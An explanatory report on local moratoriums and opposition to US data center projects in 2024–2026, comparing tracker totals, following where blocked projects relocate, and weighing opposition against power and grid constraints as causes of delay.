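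| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024–March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 12 | $64 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
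| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Canceled | Not given | Over $260 billion | Heatmap |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

These rows can't be added together because the periods overlap and a project delayed in one quarter can be canceled in the next. Heatmap's total for about nine months of 2026 is close to Relae's for nearly three years, so the trackers must differ greatly in which projects they find or how they value them. The values are usually developers' announced budgets, and a single campus can make up most of a total.

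### Where blocked projects go

The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024 after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. The plan was the largest blocked project in the original $64 billion report and accounts for more than three-quarters of the report's $18 billion in blocked investment. In August, Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport after talking with local authorities and winning the mayor's support.

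Data Center Watch counts a new proposal on another site nearby as a separate project, so the old one stays in the blocked total. Exponent criticized this practice and also said that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects on the list. The criticism of the counting is fair, but the claim about opposition doesn't fit Tract's case, at least as Data Center Watch describes it, because residents objected to the buildings' height, noise and use of local resources.

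DC Blox proposed a $500 million, 50 MW data center of up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County, Virginia. It withdrew the application in November 2024, after county staff and residents raised concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later, it announced a 65,000-square-foot building on the same site, farther from homes and behind a self-storage facility. Opponents had reduced the floor area by two-thirds, but the new location didn't need a rezoning vote. Data Center Watch still lists the whole $500 million as blocked.

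A developer can also go ahead on unincorporated land, as Project Blue's developer did after Tucson refused to annex the site. A city moratorium can't prevent this unless the county adopts one too or the city controls the site's water or power.

Moves to another state are harder to document. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents data center developers, told S&P Global that broad moratoriums can lead developers and investors "to shift projects to competing jurisdictions". The claim is plausible, but his clients benefit if officials believe it, and he gave no example in the article. Miklian notes that learning where developers go after a refusal would require following their later proposals.

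Some places adopt pauses to avoid becoming the next site. In June 2026, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause in August because developers had approached nearby communities. If enough neighboring communities adopt pauses, developers will have fewer places to move their projects. But about six in seven US counties still had no recorded restriction of any kind in October.

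Developers sometimes build despite a local refusal. Fortune reported in May that construction of a $16 billion data center began in Saline, Michigan, weeks after a local vote against it. The developer had sued, claiming that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use, and the township settled.

### The effect on national construction

The 25 data center projects that Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025 equaled about 2 percent of planned US capacity, or 6 percent of the capacity under active development. They would have used at least 4,700 MW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The research firm Wood Mackenzie put all planned US projects at 241,000 MW, with a third under active development, CIO Dive reported.

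The share is probably higher for 2026. Developers or officials canceled more than 20 projects in the first quarter, according to Fortune's May article. But a cancellation reduces national capacity only if the developer would otherwise have built the project. Many proposals were probably never firm plans, as the drop in AEP Ohio's list of prospective data centers suggests.

Spending has kept growing despite the opposition. Worldwide investment in data centers rose 57 percent in 2025 to more than $700 billion and was on course to pass $1 trillion in 2026, according to CIO Dive. In August, Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* reported that four large US technology companies had raised their investment plans. Heatmap's $260 billion can't be compared directly with the $1 trillion to estimate the share of investment that opponents stopped,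 because the $1 trillion is one year's spending worldwide, while a canceled project's budget might have been spread over many years.

Many data centers are late for reasons that have little to do with moratoriums. The data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's projects due to open in 2026 could face delays (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). The causes included limited power, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. By February, up to 11,000 MW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months.

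SemiAnalysis disputes claims that half of US data center capacity is behind schedule. It argues that such estimates rest on taking unfounded announcements at face value and misunderstanding how construction and grid connections work. The firm agrees that some projects are late, including one by Nebius in New Jersey, but says it correctly identified others as on time using its own model. Neither side considers local pauses the main cause of delays.

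A one-year moratorium in 2026 may not delay a data center that is already waiting for power, for example if the utility can't connect it until 2029. But a pause can delay a project by more than a year if it makes the developer miss a deadline for a grid study, as RCM Hill said would happen in Hill County, Texas. State action can affect far more capacity than a town's pause. Texas, one of the largest markets, halted new data center grid connections in 2026 while it audited them, according to McGuireWoods.

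### What companies say and what they have changed

DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reported the chief executive's statement that the company's cloud computing capacity for 2027 was "largely" sold out. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that customers elsewhere are also taking new capacity as soon as companies build it. Neither report shows that moratoriums caused the shortage. But a shortage makes losing a site more costly, which gives companies a reason to offer better terms to a willing town or to look for another site quickly.

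Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center business at the real estate firm JLL, told Fortune in January that opposition was "becoming a huge problem." He said opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs in seven or eight of his recent deals.

Some developers have changed their designs. Montejo told S&P Global that many new projects include their own power generation, batteries or investment in transmission lines. Google has promised to use air cooling at its new data centers, which addresses a common complaint about water use. Rising electricity costs and slow grid connections would encourage some of these changes anyway, so it's hard to say how much they are due to moratoriums.

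Companies are also changing how they seek approval. McGuireWoods advises developers to make clean energy commitments, help write legislation, and "test and shape public opinion". Tract talked with officials before making its second Arizona proposal, and DC Blox chose land that didn't need rezoning. Early talks can give a town time to negotiate better terms, but if the talks are under a nondisclosure agreement, residents may again learn of the project too late to influence it. Building on land where data centers are allowed by right can avoid a public hearing altogether, so a town that wants a say in the next project has to check which of its districts still allow them.
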